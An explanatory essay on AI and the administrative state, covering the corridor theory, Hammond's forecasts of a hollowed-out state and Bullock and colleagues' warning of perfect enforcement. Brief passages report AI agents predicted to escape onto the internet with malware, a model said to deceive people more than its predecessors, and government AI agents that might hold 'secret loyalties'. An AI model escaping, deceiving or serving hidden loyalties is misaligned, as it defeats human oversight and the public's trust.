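# Forecasts that AI will hollow out or strengthen the administrative state

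## The administrative state and the corridor between weak and despotic government

The administrative state consists of the agencies, tribunals and officials that make detailed rules, decide individual cases and enforce the law. It is the part of government that most people deal with. If a legislature passes an act requiring safe drinking water, officials then have to decide how much lead per litre counts as safe, set that limit in a regulation, sample the water, and fine companies that exceed the limit. Other officials decide whether a person with a damaged back qualifies for a disability pension, issue building permits, inspect restaurant kitchens and work out what each household owes in tax.

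Writers on AI policy have made two opposite forecasts for the administrative state. Samuel Hammond, who works at a US think tank, argues in *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) that AI will spread much faster through the private sector than through government, leaving liberal governments weaker relative to everyone else. He expects rules to become easy to evade, some agencies to lose their purpose, and private services to take over jobs that public ones used to do. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) sets a second forecast beside this one, that AI will make surveillance so cheap, and human officials so easy to do without, that a government could enforce almost any rule it liked and society would have no practical means of checking it.

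### What agencies run on

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. In *The Secular Decline of the American State*, the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman (2025) includes four abilities in a state's strength: deciding by reason and law rather than by favour, delivering services, stopping private parties from harming or cheating one another, and reforming itself as conditions change. He argues that a state with no power needs no limits, in response to constitutional lawyers' tendency to focus on limiting the state. He cites James Madison, who held that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself.

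State capacity requires information and staff time. Suppose a city has 6,000 restaurants and 20 inspectors, who each make three visits a day over 200 working days. That makes 12,000 visits a year, or two per restaurant. If the city dismisses half the inspectors, each restaurant gets one visit a year. If paperwork then limits the remaining ten to one visit a day, each restaurant gets one visit every three years. Hollowing out is this kind of loss of capacity, in which laws and agencies, here the hygiene law and the inspectorate, formally remain.

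Better information does not make up for a shortage of people or procedures. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that used a fraud-detection system to find fictitious firms. Even after inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the system's warnings.

The political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott uses the term "legibility" for how far a government can see and measure what people do. In Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), he explains it with a country road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road because it goes to Guilford, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Several other towns have their own roads to Durham, which people there also call the Durham Road. Locals can manage with these names but an ambulance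 dispatcher could not, and the state labels the road Route 77 on its maps. Similarly, in nearly every case, officials promoted permanent surnames so that each entry on a tax roll or conscription list would identify only one person. When Florence tried to record its inhabitants and their wealth in 1427, a third of households in the city gave a second name, compared with a tenth in the countryside, where the state had less of a presence.

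People also change their behavior in response to being measured. France once taxed houses by their windows and doors, which an assessor could count from outside as a rough guide to size. Peasants built and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible, which Scott says harmed their health for more than a century. Scott also points out that a state needs clear information about society whether it wants to pay disability benefits or keep watch on political enemies.

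Transaction costs are the costs of finding partners, bargaining with them, and checking that they keep the agreement. The economist Ronald Coase used them to explain why firms exist. Firms do work in-house when contracting with outsiders is troublesome enough. Hammond applies the same reasoning to governments. In principle, the neighbours of a smoky factory could own the air and sell the factory's owner permission to pollute it. But with thousands of neighbours, the costs of locating them all, agreeing on a price and monitoring the smoke would outweigh the gains. A tax on smoke is cruder but far cheaper. If some public functions exist for this reason, a technology that makes bargaining cheap removes part of the case for them.

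Monitoring costs are the money and effort needed to check whether people, firms or officials follow the rules. They matter as much inside government as outside it, because a minister in the capital has to know what a customs officer in a distant port is doing. Hammond cites work by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the US federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905. Because railroads and telegraph lines reached different places at different times, the two economists could compare places before and after they were connected. They found that politicians' growing ability to monitor distant agents was an important reason the bureaucracy grew. Their results suggest that governments stay small and run on personal trust where monitoring costs are high.

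### The corridor

The best-known recent answer to the question of how much state is too much comes from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. The book borrows Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign state, Leviathan, and places societies on a diagram with two axes.

Acemoglu (2024), in *Nobel Laureate*, a speech on the crisis of democracy, restates the definitions. The horizontal axis is the power of society, its ability to organise, act on its own norms and take part in politics even when the state and its elites resist. The vertical axis is the power of the state, which includes both the capacity of its institutions and the power of the elites who control them. The despotic Leviathan, a state that imposes its wishes without input from society, is high on the vertical axis and low on the horizontal. The absent Leviathan,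 a state too weak to keep order or protect anyone, is in the opposite corner. The corridor runs between them and contains the shackled Leviathan, a strong state that an equally strong society monitors and challenges.

Acemoglu and Robinson's 2018 slides, *The Narrow Corridor to Liberty*, use China as the example of a despotic Leviathan and the United States and Britain as examples of a shackled one. Their example of an absent Leviathan is the Tiv, a West African people who used accusations of witchcraft to cut down men who had acquired too much power. The Tiv feared that any political hierarchy would eventually lead to one group dominating the rest.

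A society has to keep changing to stay in the corridor. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that it takes all the running you can do to stay in the same place. New problems require a more capable state, and a more capable state is more dangerous unless society also becomes better organised. Advisor Perspectives' *What is Good Government, and Why Is It So Rare and Precious?* (2020) quotes a passage from the book in which they say that this effort, unlike the running in Carroll's story, is not wasteful.

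The race can also be cooperative. In Acemoglu's speech, people accept more taxation and data collection when they trust that an upstart politician cannot seize the budget or misuse the data. Expanding the administrative state therefore does not in itself push a country out of the corridor. The slides use Sweden as a counterexample to Friedrich Hayek's fear that the welfare state of the 1940s would gradually destroy the spirit of political liberty. During the Depression, a Swedish coalition of workers and farmers increased both the state's capacity and society's control over it.

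A hypothetical example illustrates how a country can leave the corridor. The power of the state and the power of society are each scored from 0 to 1, and the country is in the corridor as long as the two scores differ by no more than 0.20.

| What happens | Society | State | State minus society | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | In the corridor |
| Society weakens | 0.35 | 0.60 | +0.25 | Despotic |
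| Both grow, the state faster | 0.70 | 0.95 | +0.25 | Despotic |
| The state weakens | 0.60 | 0.35 | −0.25 | Absent |
| Both grow, society faster | 0.90 | 0.65 | −0.25 | Absent |
| Both grow at a similar pace | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.05 | In the corridor |

In the third row, society is stronger than at the start, better organised and more vocal, but has still lost control of the state. The reverse happens in the fifth row, where the government is more capable than before but the people and firms it has to govern have gained power faster.

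A real corridor would not have such neat edges. *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022), a formal version of the theory, derives the regions from a contest. Let *x* be society's capacity and *s* the capacity of the state, which an elite controls. In each period the two sides fight over the economy's income, and the elite wins if *s* ≥ *x* + σ, where σ is luck, equally likely to favour either side. Capacity declines unless the side that holds it keeps investing. An extra unit is most likely to change the result when *s* and *x* are close, so both sides invest heavily then and invest less when one is far ahead. A side whose capacity has fallen below a certain threshold also needs extra resources for every unit it tries to rebuild.

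Three stable outcomes follow: the capacities of state and society both rise to 1, society's falls to 0 while the state's settles below 1, or the state's falls to 0 while society's settles below 1. The despotic state, the second outcome, ends up with less capacity than the balanced one because an elite without a serious rival has little reason to keep building capacity.

A government can dismiss its experts quickly, but it cannot quickly hire people with decades of specialised experience. Sitaraman calls this the asymmetry of building and breaking. Acemoglu holds, however, that a society can re-enter the corridor between weak and despotic government after leaving it, and gives postwar Germany as the example.

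The model also implies that the same shock can have opposite effects. If society stays at 0.60 in the invented scheme and the state's power grows by 0.25, a state that began at 0.35 rises to 0.60 and enters the corridor. One that began at 0.60 rises to 0.85 and leaves it on the despotic side, while one that began at 0.10 reaches only 0.35 and stays absent. Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the three paths with Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro, where the shock was new military pressure. Bullock and colleagues treat AI as the shock. Whether AI would push a society out of the corridor toward a despotic state or a weak one must then depend partly on where the society stood beforehand.

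### Two kinds of state power

The vertical axis is ambiguous because people mean two different things when they call a state powerful, as Michael Mann (1984) observed in *The autonomous power of the state*. Despotic power is the range of actions that the state's elite can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in civil society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to penetrate society and carry out decisions throughout the territory, roughly what later writers call state capacity. Mann illustrates the difference with a queen who can have anyone at hand beheaded on a whim, while people out of her sight are fairly safe.

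Leaders of modern democracies, by contrast, cannot execute opponents or seize their property at will, but their governments can assess income and tax it at source, which Mann says no state could do before about 1850. Mann combines the two dimensions into four ideal types.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal (medieval European kingdoms) | Bureaucratic (modern capitalist democracies) |
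| **High despotic power** | Imperial (ancient Rome, Egypt) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union) |

Mann treats the dimensions as independent in principle, though they affect each other in practice. A state with more reach makes more binding rules, so it is more likely to exercise despotic power over individuals and perhaps over marginal groups, even in a democracy. Despotism can also reduce a state's reach. Mann judges that neither Nazi Germany nor the Soviet Union mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

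Mann's table separates infrastructural power from despotic power, so it is misleading to treat a state "hollowed out" by AI and one "supercharged" by it as two ends of one scale. A government might dismiss half its tax auditors and food inspectors in the same year that its leader gains the power to cancel any firm's licence without a hearing. It would collect less tax and miss more filthy kitchens, but it would also frighten every firm within its reach. It would have lost infrastructural power and gained despotic power, moving from the bureaucratic box towards the imperial one.

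Such a move is hard to show on the corridor diagram. The 2018 slides define the power of the state as the elite's ability to dominate society together with the capacity of state institutions, so the dismissals push the government down the axis and the licensing power pushes it up. The 2022 article puts only state capacity on that axis and traces the concept to Mann's infrastructural power. Under that definition, the dismissals still push the government down, but the licensing power may not push it up. To place a real government on the diagram, one has to ask separately whether it can still carry out its decisions and whether it still has to negotiate them with anyone.

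Mann also doubted that any technique of power belongs by nature to the state or to society. Writing began in Mesopotamia with temple scribes who recorded property and debts, and for a long time it stayed within the bureaucracy and supported despotic rule. Once alphabets and parchment made writing simpler, traders and village priests took it up, and the loosely federated peoples among whom they lived came to rival the empires. Techniques have also moved from society to the state. The Soviet state's systems of communication, surveillance and accountancy resembled those that Western capitalist firms had pioneered.

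## Samuel Hammond's 2023 forecast of a shrinking state

Samuel Hammond made the fullest case that AI will hollow out government in *AI and Leviathan*, three essays that the Foundation for American Innovation posted between 23 August and 11 September 2023. He was an anarchist in his teens but came to believe that individual rights and the rule of law historically depended on strong central governments. So he does not treat the weaker state he forecasts as a victory for freedom.

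### The x-ray glasses

Hammond opens the first essay by imagining that one day anybody can get cheap glasses that look ordinary but let the wearer see through walls and clothing, even in old photographs. A wearer might notice a lump on a friend's thyroid and catch the cancer early. But privacy would vanish overnight, because people built their homes, offices and locker rooms on the assumption that nobody can see through walls.

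Hammond describes three ways society could respond. Culture could change until people no longer minded nudity or expected privacy. People could adapt by wearing lead underwear and lining their walls. Or the government could ban or restrict the glasses, which would require officials with the power to inspect everyone's eyewear and punish offenders. He thinks a voluntary agreement to leave the glasses off could not last, because each person gains from wearing a pair whatever the others do. Everyone would end up with a pair, even if they all preferred the old world.

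Hammond thinks AI resembles the glasses because it finds information in signals that nobody could previously read. Software can already locate people in a room from disturbances in the Wi-Fi signal, and can identify someone by their gait.

Hammond's real-life example is the aftermath of the September 11 attacks, when the United States used all three responses. It fortified its airports and borders, Congress passed the Patriot Act and funded new surveillance, and the public got used to the checks. He considers this an overreaction. Fear of flying plausibly caused about 1,600 extra traffic deaths in the next year, and the security measures remained after the fear faded.

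An airport can impose such checks because it controls who enters. Hammond expects AI to create security and privacy risks nearly everywhere, and more shared spaces to operate like airports as a result. If a government does the screening everywhere, the result is what he calls an AI Leviathan, with surveillance on the Chinese model. If the government fails to adapt, private organisations will do it on their own premises for people who accept their terms, and the state will fragment. He sees liberal democracy as precariously balanced between these outcomes, and spends most of the other two essays on fragmentation.

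### Why cheaper bargaining could shrink government

The argument in the second essay builds on Coase's account of transaction costs and has five steps:

1. Governments, like firms, take on jobs that would cost more to arrange by contract.
2. AI lowers transaction costs, so contracts become a practical way to do some of those jobs.
3. AI spreads much faster through companies than through agencies.
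4. Rights and procedures stop liberal governments from using AI in some of the ways open to companies.
5. Liberal governments therefore lose power relative to the rest of society.

This process doesn't depend on officials knowing Coase's theory. A company that does the wrong jobs in-house loses money and either reorganises or closes. Governments face weaker and less direct pressure. Investors and workers can go elsewhere, bondholders can force reforms, or in extreme cases the territory can break up, as the Soviet Union did. An agency can therefore keep doing a job for years after somebody else could do it more cheaply.

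Hammond illustrates how the law holds government back by imagining a lie detector that is right 99.999% of the time. The US Fifth Amendment protects people from having to incriminate themselves, so the accused could refuse the test. Most private organisations face no such limit. US law does forbid employers to compel lie-detector tests, but Hammond thinks the ban becomes unenforceable once a secret recording of an employee's face is enough for a test.

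Lower transaction costs do not by themselves favour the private side, though. Suppose controlling some kind of pollution costs $100 a household through private contracts and $60 through an agency, so the agency does it. AI then cuts the private cost to $40. If the agency still needs $60, private contracts are now cheaper. But if the agency also adopts AI and cuts its cost to $30, it keeps the job and can probably afford to take on more.

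Hammond accepts part of this. He writes that AI might let regulators micromanage things they could never see before, or might let a much smaller bureaucracy enforce its rules automatically, and he leaves open which will happen. He cites the railroads and telegraph of the nineteenth century, when bureaucracy grew as monitoring got cheaper. His forecast of a weaker state therefore depends almost entirely on how far government lags in adopting AI and how tightly the law constrains it.

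### Overload, obsolescence and private substitutes

Overload happens when people use AI to produce more claims, filings or evasive schemes than officials can handle. In *The Narrow Path*, a 2025 podcast interview from the Center for Humane Technology, Hammond imagines everyone having an AI lawyer and suing one another constantly, until the courts either adopt AI judges or can no longer keep up. He compares this to a denial-of-service attack, which crashes a website by sending it more requests than it can answer. Unlike the requests in such an attack, each lawsuit may be legitimate.

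An agency becomes obsolete when the problem it deals with goes away. Hammond asks whether the United States would still need its National Highway Traffic Safety Administration if driverless cars ended road deaths. He is not sure the agency would close, and thinks it might grow into something else. Its work might not disappear either, since somebody would still have to decide whether each new version of the driving software was safe.

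Private substitutes draw people away from a public service that still exists, as Uber and Lyft drew passengers away from licensed taxis. Hammond suggests there could be an Uber for drug approvals or commercial disputes. In the third essay he gives three reasons why private organisations might do such jobs better. They do not have to respect people's rights as a government does. Competition, reputation and explicit contracts make them easier to trust. They can also refuse entry to anyone who rejects their terms.

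These changes would affect state capacity differently. An overloaded court is a clear case of hollowing out, since people still need it. If a road-safety agency closes because cars no longer crash, the public loses nothing it needs. The effect of a private substitute depends on whether the government can still set and enforce terms for the provider.

### The predictions for 2024 to 2027

In the third essay, Hammond turns the argument into a dated scenario, which he calls informed speculation and makes conditional on a US government that "evolves minimally or not at all". The first period runs to the end of 2027, so a prediction for that period that had not come true by December 2026 still has a year left.

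| Prediction for 2024–2027 | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Science starts to accelerate | Met |
| News media and Hollywood lead the fight against AI as copyright fades | Partly met |
| Companies automate routine work, with an effect like the downsizing of the late 1990s | Partly met |
| Weakly agentic AIs escape onto the internet and infect computers with malware | Partly met |
| Countries rush to nationalise computing and telecommunications | Missed so far |
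| The vast majority of online content is synthetic | Too vague |
| Shared narratives break down | Too vague |
| Platforms shut out bots and discussion moves to secure channels | Too vague |
| Society feels far less legible | Too vague |

The forecast's clearest success is in science. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* (November 2026), Hammond wrote that in an afternoon, and for a few hundred dollars, frontier models make mathematical discoveries worthy of a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) also reports that AI is speeding up research, and that this could create a runaway loop.

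The malware prediction is harder to score. Hammond writes that current systems can exploit software flaws that went unnoticed for decades. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *AI #195*, reported another weekly rise in cyber incidents in mid-November. Most came with assurances that they were not attacks, and that AI had overloaded a system or a hurried security patch had crashed it. Zvi's tone suggests he was not entirely reassured. AI clearly has the dangerous abilities now, but Hammond compared the malware he predicted to the Morris worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet in 1988, and neither account describes an AI doing that.

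Hammond was right about the fight over copyright. Hollywood's screenwriters were already on strike, partly over AI, when he wrote the essay, and news publishers and authors later sued OpenAI. But copyright has not faded, and his think tank posted a brief in the OpenAI litigation as recently as October 2026.

Companies now use language models widely for data collection, paperwork and compliance. The comparison with the 1990s supports few other specific predictions. US unemployment fell in the late 1990s even as large firms cut staff, so almost any national employment figure would be consistent with the comparison.

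The global rush to nationalise computing has not happened. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would give the federal government significant control over AI, according to R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* (2026), which opposes it, but this is only one senator's bill. China has put large sums of state money into data centres, as Hammond noted in the 2025 interview, but that is investment rather than seizure.

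Some of Hammond's predictions are vague. He does not say whether to count online content by pages, words or what people read, and these measures could give very different answers. The more discussion moves into encrypted channels, the harder it becomes to measure how much has moved.

This score has little bearing on whether the state is shrinking, because none of these predictions is about an agency losing capacity. The only prediction about government action, the rush to nationalise, would have made states bigger. At most, the early record suggests that Hammond is fairly good at forecasting technology.

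### The predictions for 2028 and after

Most of the trouble for agencies comes in 2032–2035.

| Period | Selected predictions | Possible checks |
|---|---|---|
| 2028–2031 | AI matches people on most tasks by 2029. AI lobbyists and robocallers swamp Congress. Powerful models must undergo safety evaluations. | Messages per congressional office; whether federal law requires the evaluations |
| 2032–2035 | New drugs pile up at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Labour and competition regulators enforce only a sliver of their remit. Courts sort cases by type, and many disputes go to AI arbitrators. | Drug approval times; enforcement actions per complaint; civil filings per judge; number of private arbitrations |
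| 2036–2039 | Families leave public schools in large numbers. Neighbourhoods run their own surveillance. The federal government works mainly through contractors. | School enrolment; contractors' share of federal spending |
| 2040 onward | Many cities give up their charters and become company towns. Much of the United States is lawless. | City charters; whether federal courts and tax collectors still operate across the country |

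Hammond expects high-trust countries with ministerial government to adapt through sweeping civil service reforms in the early 2030s. In the United States, he expects the same reforms to stall in interagency reviews, lawsuits, the Senate filibuster, procurement rules and union protests. In his forecast, federal inspectors still visit farms and workplaces, but consumers put more trust in AI underwriters and in platforms that check compliance automatically. Private satellites and sensors displace the National Weather Service. By the late 2030s, the federal government is "a glorified nexus of competitive contracts".

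In Hammond's forecast, countries after 2040 fall into three types: Chinese-style police states or Gulf-style monarchies, failed states, and open societies with strong digital governments like Estonia's. These correspond closely to Acemoglu and Robinson's despotic, absent and shackled Leviathans. America would be a failed state if not for an "archipelago" of small jurisdictions, some of them flourishing. In one, a free city in California, engineers are about to switch on a superintelligence, and no government can stop them. Hammond argues that the order in which AI risks arrive matters, because milder disruption could destroy the institutions that people will need when the most dangerous systems arrive.

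Several of the checks need a baseline. Hammond predicts that "right to try" laws, which let seriously ill patients take unapproved drugs, will provide a way around the FDA in the 2030s. But most US states had passed such laws before Congress passed a federal one in 2018, so only laws that go further should count. Agencies also lose capacity for reasons unrelated to AI. If the Federal Trade Commission brings half as many cases after a budget cut, it has been hollowed out, but not for the reason Hammond gives. A better fit for his theory would be the commission resolving a shrinking share of complaints because AI-written ones had multiplied while its staff held steady.

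AI is advancing faster than Hammond forecast. He took his 2029 date from a forecast by the research group Epoch AI, and expected shortages of data and computing power to prevent a sudden jump to superintelligence. By November 2026 he was calling frontier models "already Super Intelligent by any commonsense definition", and Croxton was reporting that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive in 2027. If technology drives institutions as Hammond describes, agencies should also run into trouble early. If they were still coping well in 2032, that would be strong evidence against his forecast.

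### The February 2026 interview

On 11 February 2026 Hammond returned to the subject on *ForeCast*, the podcast of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He repeated many of his earlier points, including those about falling transaction costs and flooded courts and regulators. He also discussed Estonia again, this time as a "government-as-API", meaning a government whose services other software can use directly.

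Hammond later gave more attention to the danger of a strong state. His 2023 essays had mostly left extreme monitoring to private organisations, because the US constitution restrains the government. In 2025 he told the Center for Humane Technology that some kind of surveillance state was probably inevitable and that the question was how to limit and govern it. In the 2026 interview he argued that perfect enforcement of existing laws, with the authorities catching nearly every breach, would be effectively totalitarian.

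His view of the Gulf also seems to have changed. In 2023 he grouped Gulf monarchies with police states. In a 2026 interview with Fin Moorhouse, published by Forethought, he discussed the United Arab Emirates as a preview of government in a world without scarcity and suggested that states might come to look more like Dubai than Denmark. He also asked whether twentieth-century social democracy had depended on twentieth-century technology. When Moorhouse remarked that conditions were presumably quite different for guest workers, Hammond replied that the Emirates were better than others in the region and that Qatar was "pretty bad".

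Most residents of the Emirates are foreigners with no political rights, so Moorhouse's remark bears directly on whether society can check such a state. Dubai and Estonia are also hard to describe as hollowed out, since both have governments that get a great deal done.

In 2023, Hammond used the label *techno-feudalist* for the default path, in which government fails to keep up. One listener got the impression that he likes part of this outcome. A newsletter post about the interview, *the black chord* (2026), describes his personal preference as a form of technofeudalism, in which people state their preferences and choose products instead of taking part in politics.

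### How much government adapts

Private bargaining may not get as cheap as Hammond's argument requires. A Lawfare podcast on AI and legal services discussed three obstacles to lower legal costs: rules that reserve legal work for licensed lawyers, arms races between opposing parties, and the need for human oversight. In an arms race, for example, if AI cuts the cost of a legal document by 90% and each side then files ten times as many, both sides spend as much as before and the judge has ten times as much to read. AI would then overload the courts without making private contracts any cheaper to enforce.

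Choosing a partner may also stay difficult. *the black chord* points out that employers still struggle to pick good staff. It takes so long to find out whether a choice was right that developers cannot easily train an AI on the results.

The history Hammond cites only partly supports his forecast. He says the printing press brought civil wars and uprisings but ultimately led to the consolidation of the modern nation-state, so a technology can help dissenters first and governments later. Even in his scenario for the 2040s, strong states use AI to conquer their failed neighbours.

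The forecast's weakest assumption is that government will hardly adapt. Hammond's own example counts against it, since Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the 2001 attacks. Officials have also started using AI. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes a Colombian judge who used AI to help with a ruling in 2023, and a US federal judge, Kevin Newsom, who began consulting it a year later on the ordinary meaning of words in statutes. Hammond said in 2025 that most of the congressional offices he talked to used ChatGPT regularly, in violation of their own guidelines. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the White House went further in October 2026, when it announced a group led by the director of national intelligence that includes the vice president and the treasury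 secretary.

So "not at all" is already wrong. "Minimally" is harder to dismiss, because using AI does not necessarily increase how much work gets done. For example, a judge who asks a chatbot what a word means may not decide more cases. Hammond makes a similar point about the FDA. Computer models of the human body might one day predict a drug's effects without human trials, but he says the law requires the present system of trials, so giving officials an AI assistant would not be enough. Congress would have to change the law, and according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026), it had yet to choose between a coalition that wants to constrain AI and one that wants to speed up its adoption.

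Hammond thinks reform is possible. He told the Center for Humane Technology that the United States had in effect refounded its government under Abraham Lincoln and again under Franklin Roosevelt. But companies constantly fail and make room for new ones, whereas there is only one federal government. He had hoped that DOGE, the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, would overcome the usual obstacles, but he judged the result "a huge mixed bag". The useful work, in his view, included attempts to fix mundane problems, such as incompatible systems that kept health department officials from sharing files.

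Other writers have more confidence in existing institutions. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends markets and democracy as ways of correcting errors, even in the far future, and favours adapting them over designing radical replacements. That is a reason to think adaptation can work, but not that Congress will do it in time. *AI as Social Technology* makes the sharper criticism that speculative writing about AI treats it as a solvent for human institutions and describes those institutions in very stylised terms. This applies only partly to Hammond, who names particular agencies and legal obstacles but has the agencies do almost nothing in response for fifteen years.

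Bullock warns in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* that a government that adopts AI too slowly lets bad actors outmaneuver it, while one that adopts it too fast risks harmful surveillance. Hammond predicted in 2023 that the largest models would be easy to control, and said in 2025 that more powerful models had in some ways become easier to align. Aza Raskin, one of his interviewers, replied that OpenAI's o3 model deceived people more than its predecessors had. By November 2026 Hammond was also warning against using untested AI agents on government systems, because some might have "secret loyalties".

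## The opposing forecast of cheap surveillance and obedient AI officials

A government that adopted AI as fast as companies do would avoid much of the trouble in Hammond's 2023 scenario, but it might become too powerful for society to check. Hammond, Justin Bullock and Seb Krier describe that danger in their 2025 paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that does at least as well as 90% of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks.

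Cheap surveillance and obedient AI officials could arrive separately. A city could connect AI to its cameras and keep its human police, and a ministry could replace its clerks with AI without collecting any new data.

### Perfect enforcement

Most security camera footage goes unwatched, because officers usually look through it only after somebody reports a crime. Bullock and colleagues expect AI models to analyse the video continuously instead. They think governments would enforce existing laws more strictly and start monitoring things they had never monitored before. The extreme case is perfect enforcement, in which governments would punish even the small breaches that officials used to ignore.

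The savings in labour can be very large. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture on AI and presidential power, Rozenshtein (2025) says that 20 people using Project Maven, the US Defense Department's system for analysing video, can do work that once took 2,000. At that ratio, a police force with enough staff to watch 100 cameras could watch 10,000.

Suppose the fine for rolling through a stop sign is $200 and the police catch one offence in a hundred, so each offence costs the driver $2 on average. If cameras caught every offence, someone who rolls through a stop sign 100 times a year would go from paying about $200 a year to paying $20,000, even though the law hadn't changed. Most drivers would start making full stops long before they owed that much. The legislature may have chosen $200 because the police catch so few offenders, and it would have to cut the fine to $2 to keep the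 average penalty per offence the same.

Rozenshtein makes a similar argument about federal law. Congress set harsh penalties assuming that prosecutors would concentrate on serious cases. Because agencies have limited resources, the Supreme Court has generally let them decide which cases not to pursue. If AI removes that limit, a president could claim that the constitutional duty to execute the laws faithfully permits or even requires total enforcement. Rozenshtein imagines a president ordering the Department of Homeland Security to build a system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and automatically starts a case against each one.

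Detecting every offence but punishing selectively could be worse than punishing every offence automatically. A city's cameras might record 50 minor offences a year by the average driver, while the mayor's office fines only drivers who have criticised the mayor. Every fine would be legally correct, but the mayor's friends would escape the fines that a fully automatic system would give them. In Mann's terms, the cameras increase infrastructural power, while the freedom to choose whom to fine increases despotic power.

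Perfect enforcement also requires extremely accurate technology. Rozenshtein puts the accuracy of the best facial recognition above 99.9%. Suppose a camera system checks a million drivers a day, 1% of them break a rule, and the system misjudges one driver in a thousand, guilty or innocent. It would catch 9,990 offenders and wrongly accuse 990 innocent drivers. About 9% of its fines would therefore be mistakes, and somebody would have to hear the appeals.

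### The Tesla recall

Bullock and colleagues illustrate perfect enforcement with Tesla's 2022 recall of cars whose "Full Self-Driving" software rolled through stop signs. They say the software picked up the habit from data on human drivers, who often do the same at empty junctions. Police officers can let a human driver off, but regulators can see every rolling stop the software makes. They think it would seem draconian to hold people to the same standard.

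In the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which it submitted to the road-safety agency NHTSA, Tesla instead describes the rolling stop as a feature that it designed. The car could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour only if the feature was turned on in the settings, visibility was good, the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

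Tesla released the feature in October 2020. It met with the agency twice in January 2022 and decided on a recall the day after the second meeting, although it knew of no crashes or injuries. Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and switched the feature off with a software update.

This makes the recall slightly different from the paper's example. Tesla's conditions are roughly what a sensible police officer might consider before letting a driver off, but once Tesla had written them into software, the regulator was dealing with a deliberate policy of breaking the rule. Nobody had to catch individual cars, because two meetings and an update were enough to stop the whole fleet from breaking the rule, which is even cheaper than pointing a camera at every junction.

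Bullock and colleagues also see a possible benefit in automated enforcement. It would expose laws that are tolerable only because officials enforce them leniently, and put pressure on legislatures to reform them. The Tesla case does not support this, since the company changed its software and the rule about stop signs stayed the same.

Reform probably depends on who is penalized. If cameras fined millions of motorists $200 for every rolling stop, they would quickly complain to politicians. People who overstay their visas cannot vote, so perfect enforcement of immigration law would put much less pressure on politicians. The groups with the least political influence might therefore live under perfect enforcement the longest.

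### From a detected offence to a punishment

Detecting offences does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. A police force with thousands of new cameras could fall behind on its warnings, as the tax department with the fraud-detection system did.

The Netherlands largely solved this problem for speeding. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how several people used to handle a case. A police officer stopped the car and might only give a warning. If the driver did not pay the fine, a prosecutor could reduce it or drop the case, and a judge might eventually hear it. If the driver still refused to pay, usually not much happened.

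In 1990 the country moved these offences from criminal to administrative law. Cameras photographed licence plates, police staff entered the data, and computers at a new central agency sent out the fines. Drivers could appeal to a prosecutor, but few did. At first, the penalty notices did not give the agency's telephone number.

When the Dutch government reformed its law to suit automated enforcement, it made the law stricter, whereas Bullock and colleagues hope for more leniency. Before the change, a prosecutor could reduce a fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. Afterwards, the fine was fixed whatever the circumstances, which made cases much easier for a computer to process.

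Courts and constitutional rights are another obstacle, as in Hammond's example of the near-perfect lie detector. But Rozenshtein warns that some rights might favour automation. A system that treats identical offences identically could satisfy the US guarantee of equal protection, and one that makes fewer mistakes than human officials could satisfy due process. Those rights protect people more from arbitrary treatment than from harsh rules applied evenly.

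Limits on collecting data would do more to prevent perfect enforcement. Bullock and colleagues discuss technologies that analyse encrypted data, so that an agency could answer a particular question without seeing everyone's records. They suggest that the law could let officials bypass these protections in specific, well-defined circumstances. People could also use AI to hide their activities, which would start what Bullock and colleagues call a "legibility arms race".

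### Railroads and the growth of the US government

The best evidence that cheaper monitoring makes states bigger is the study of US officials that Hammond cites, now in its final version. In *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem*, Mastrorocco and Teso (2026) digitised the US government's lists of its employees from 1817 to 1905. They left out the military and the post office, among others. The remaining workforce grew from 917 people in 1817 to 5,856 in 1859 and 79,835 in 1905.

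They wanted to know whether a county was more likely to have at least one federal employee once officials could travel between it and Washington more quickly. Railroads also brought trade and gave the government more to tax. To separate the effect of faster travel from these changes, they compared counties with similar amounts of local railroad building and similar improvements in access to markets, but different changes in travel time to the capital.

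Two Ohio counties illustrate the method. Neither Medina nor Adams gained any track between 1840 and 1860, and distant railroads improved their access to markets by about the same amount. But in the 1840s, the journey to Washington got 20% shorter from Medina and only 4% shorter from Adams. In the 1850s, it got 33% shorter from Medina and 48% shorter from Adams.

Cutting travel time by one standard deviation, measured on a logarithmic scale, raised the probability of a federal presence by about 10 percentage points, or roughly a third of the average. If travel times had stayed at their 1820 level, an estimated 404 fewer counties would have had a federal presence at the start of the twentieth century, 24% below the actual number. Faster journeys to New York, Chicago and six other large cities had no such effect, which suggests that the effect came from the connection to the seat of government.

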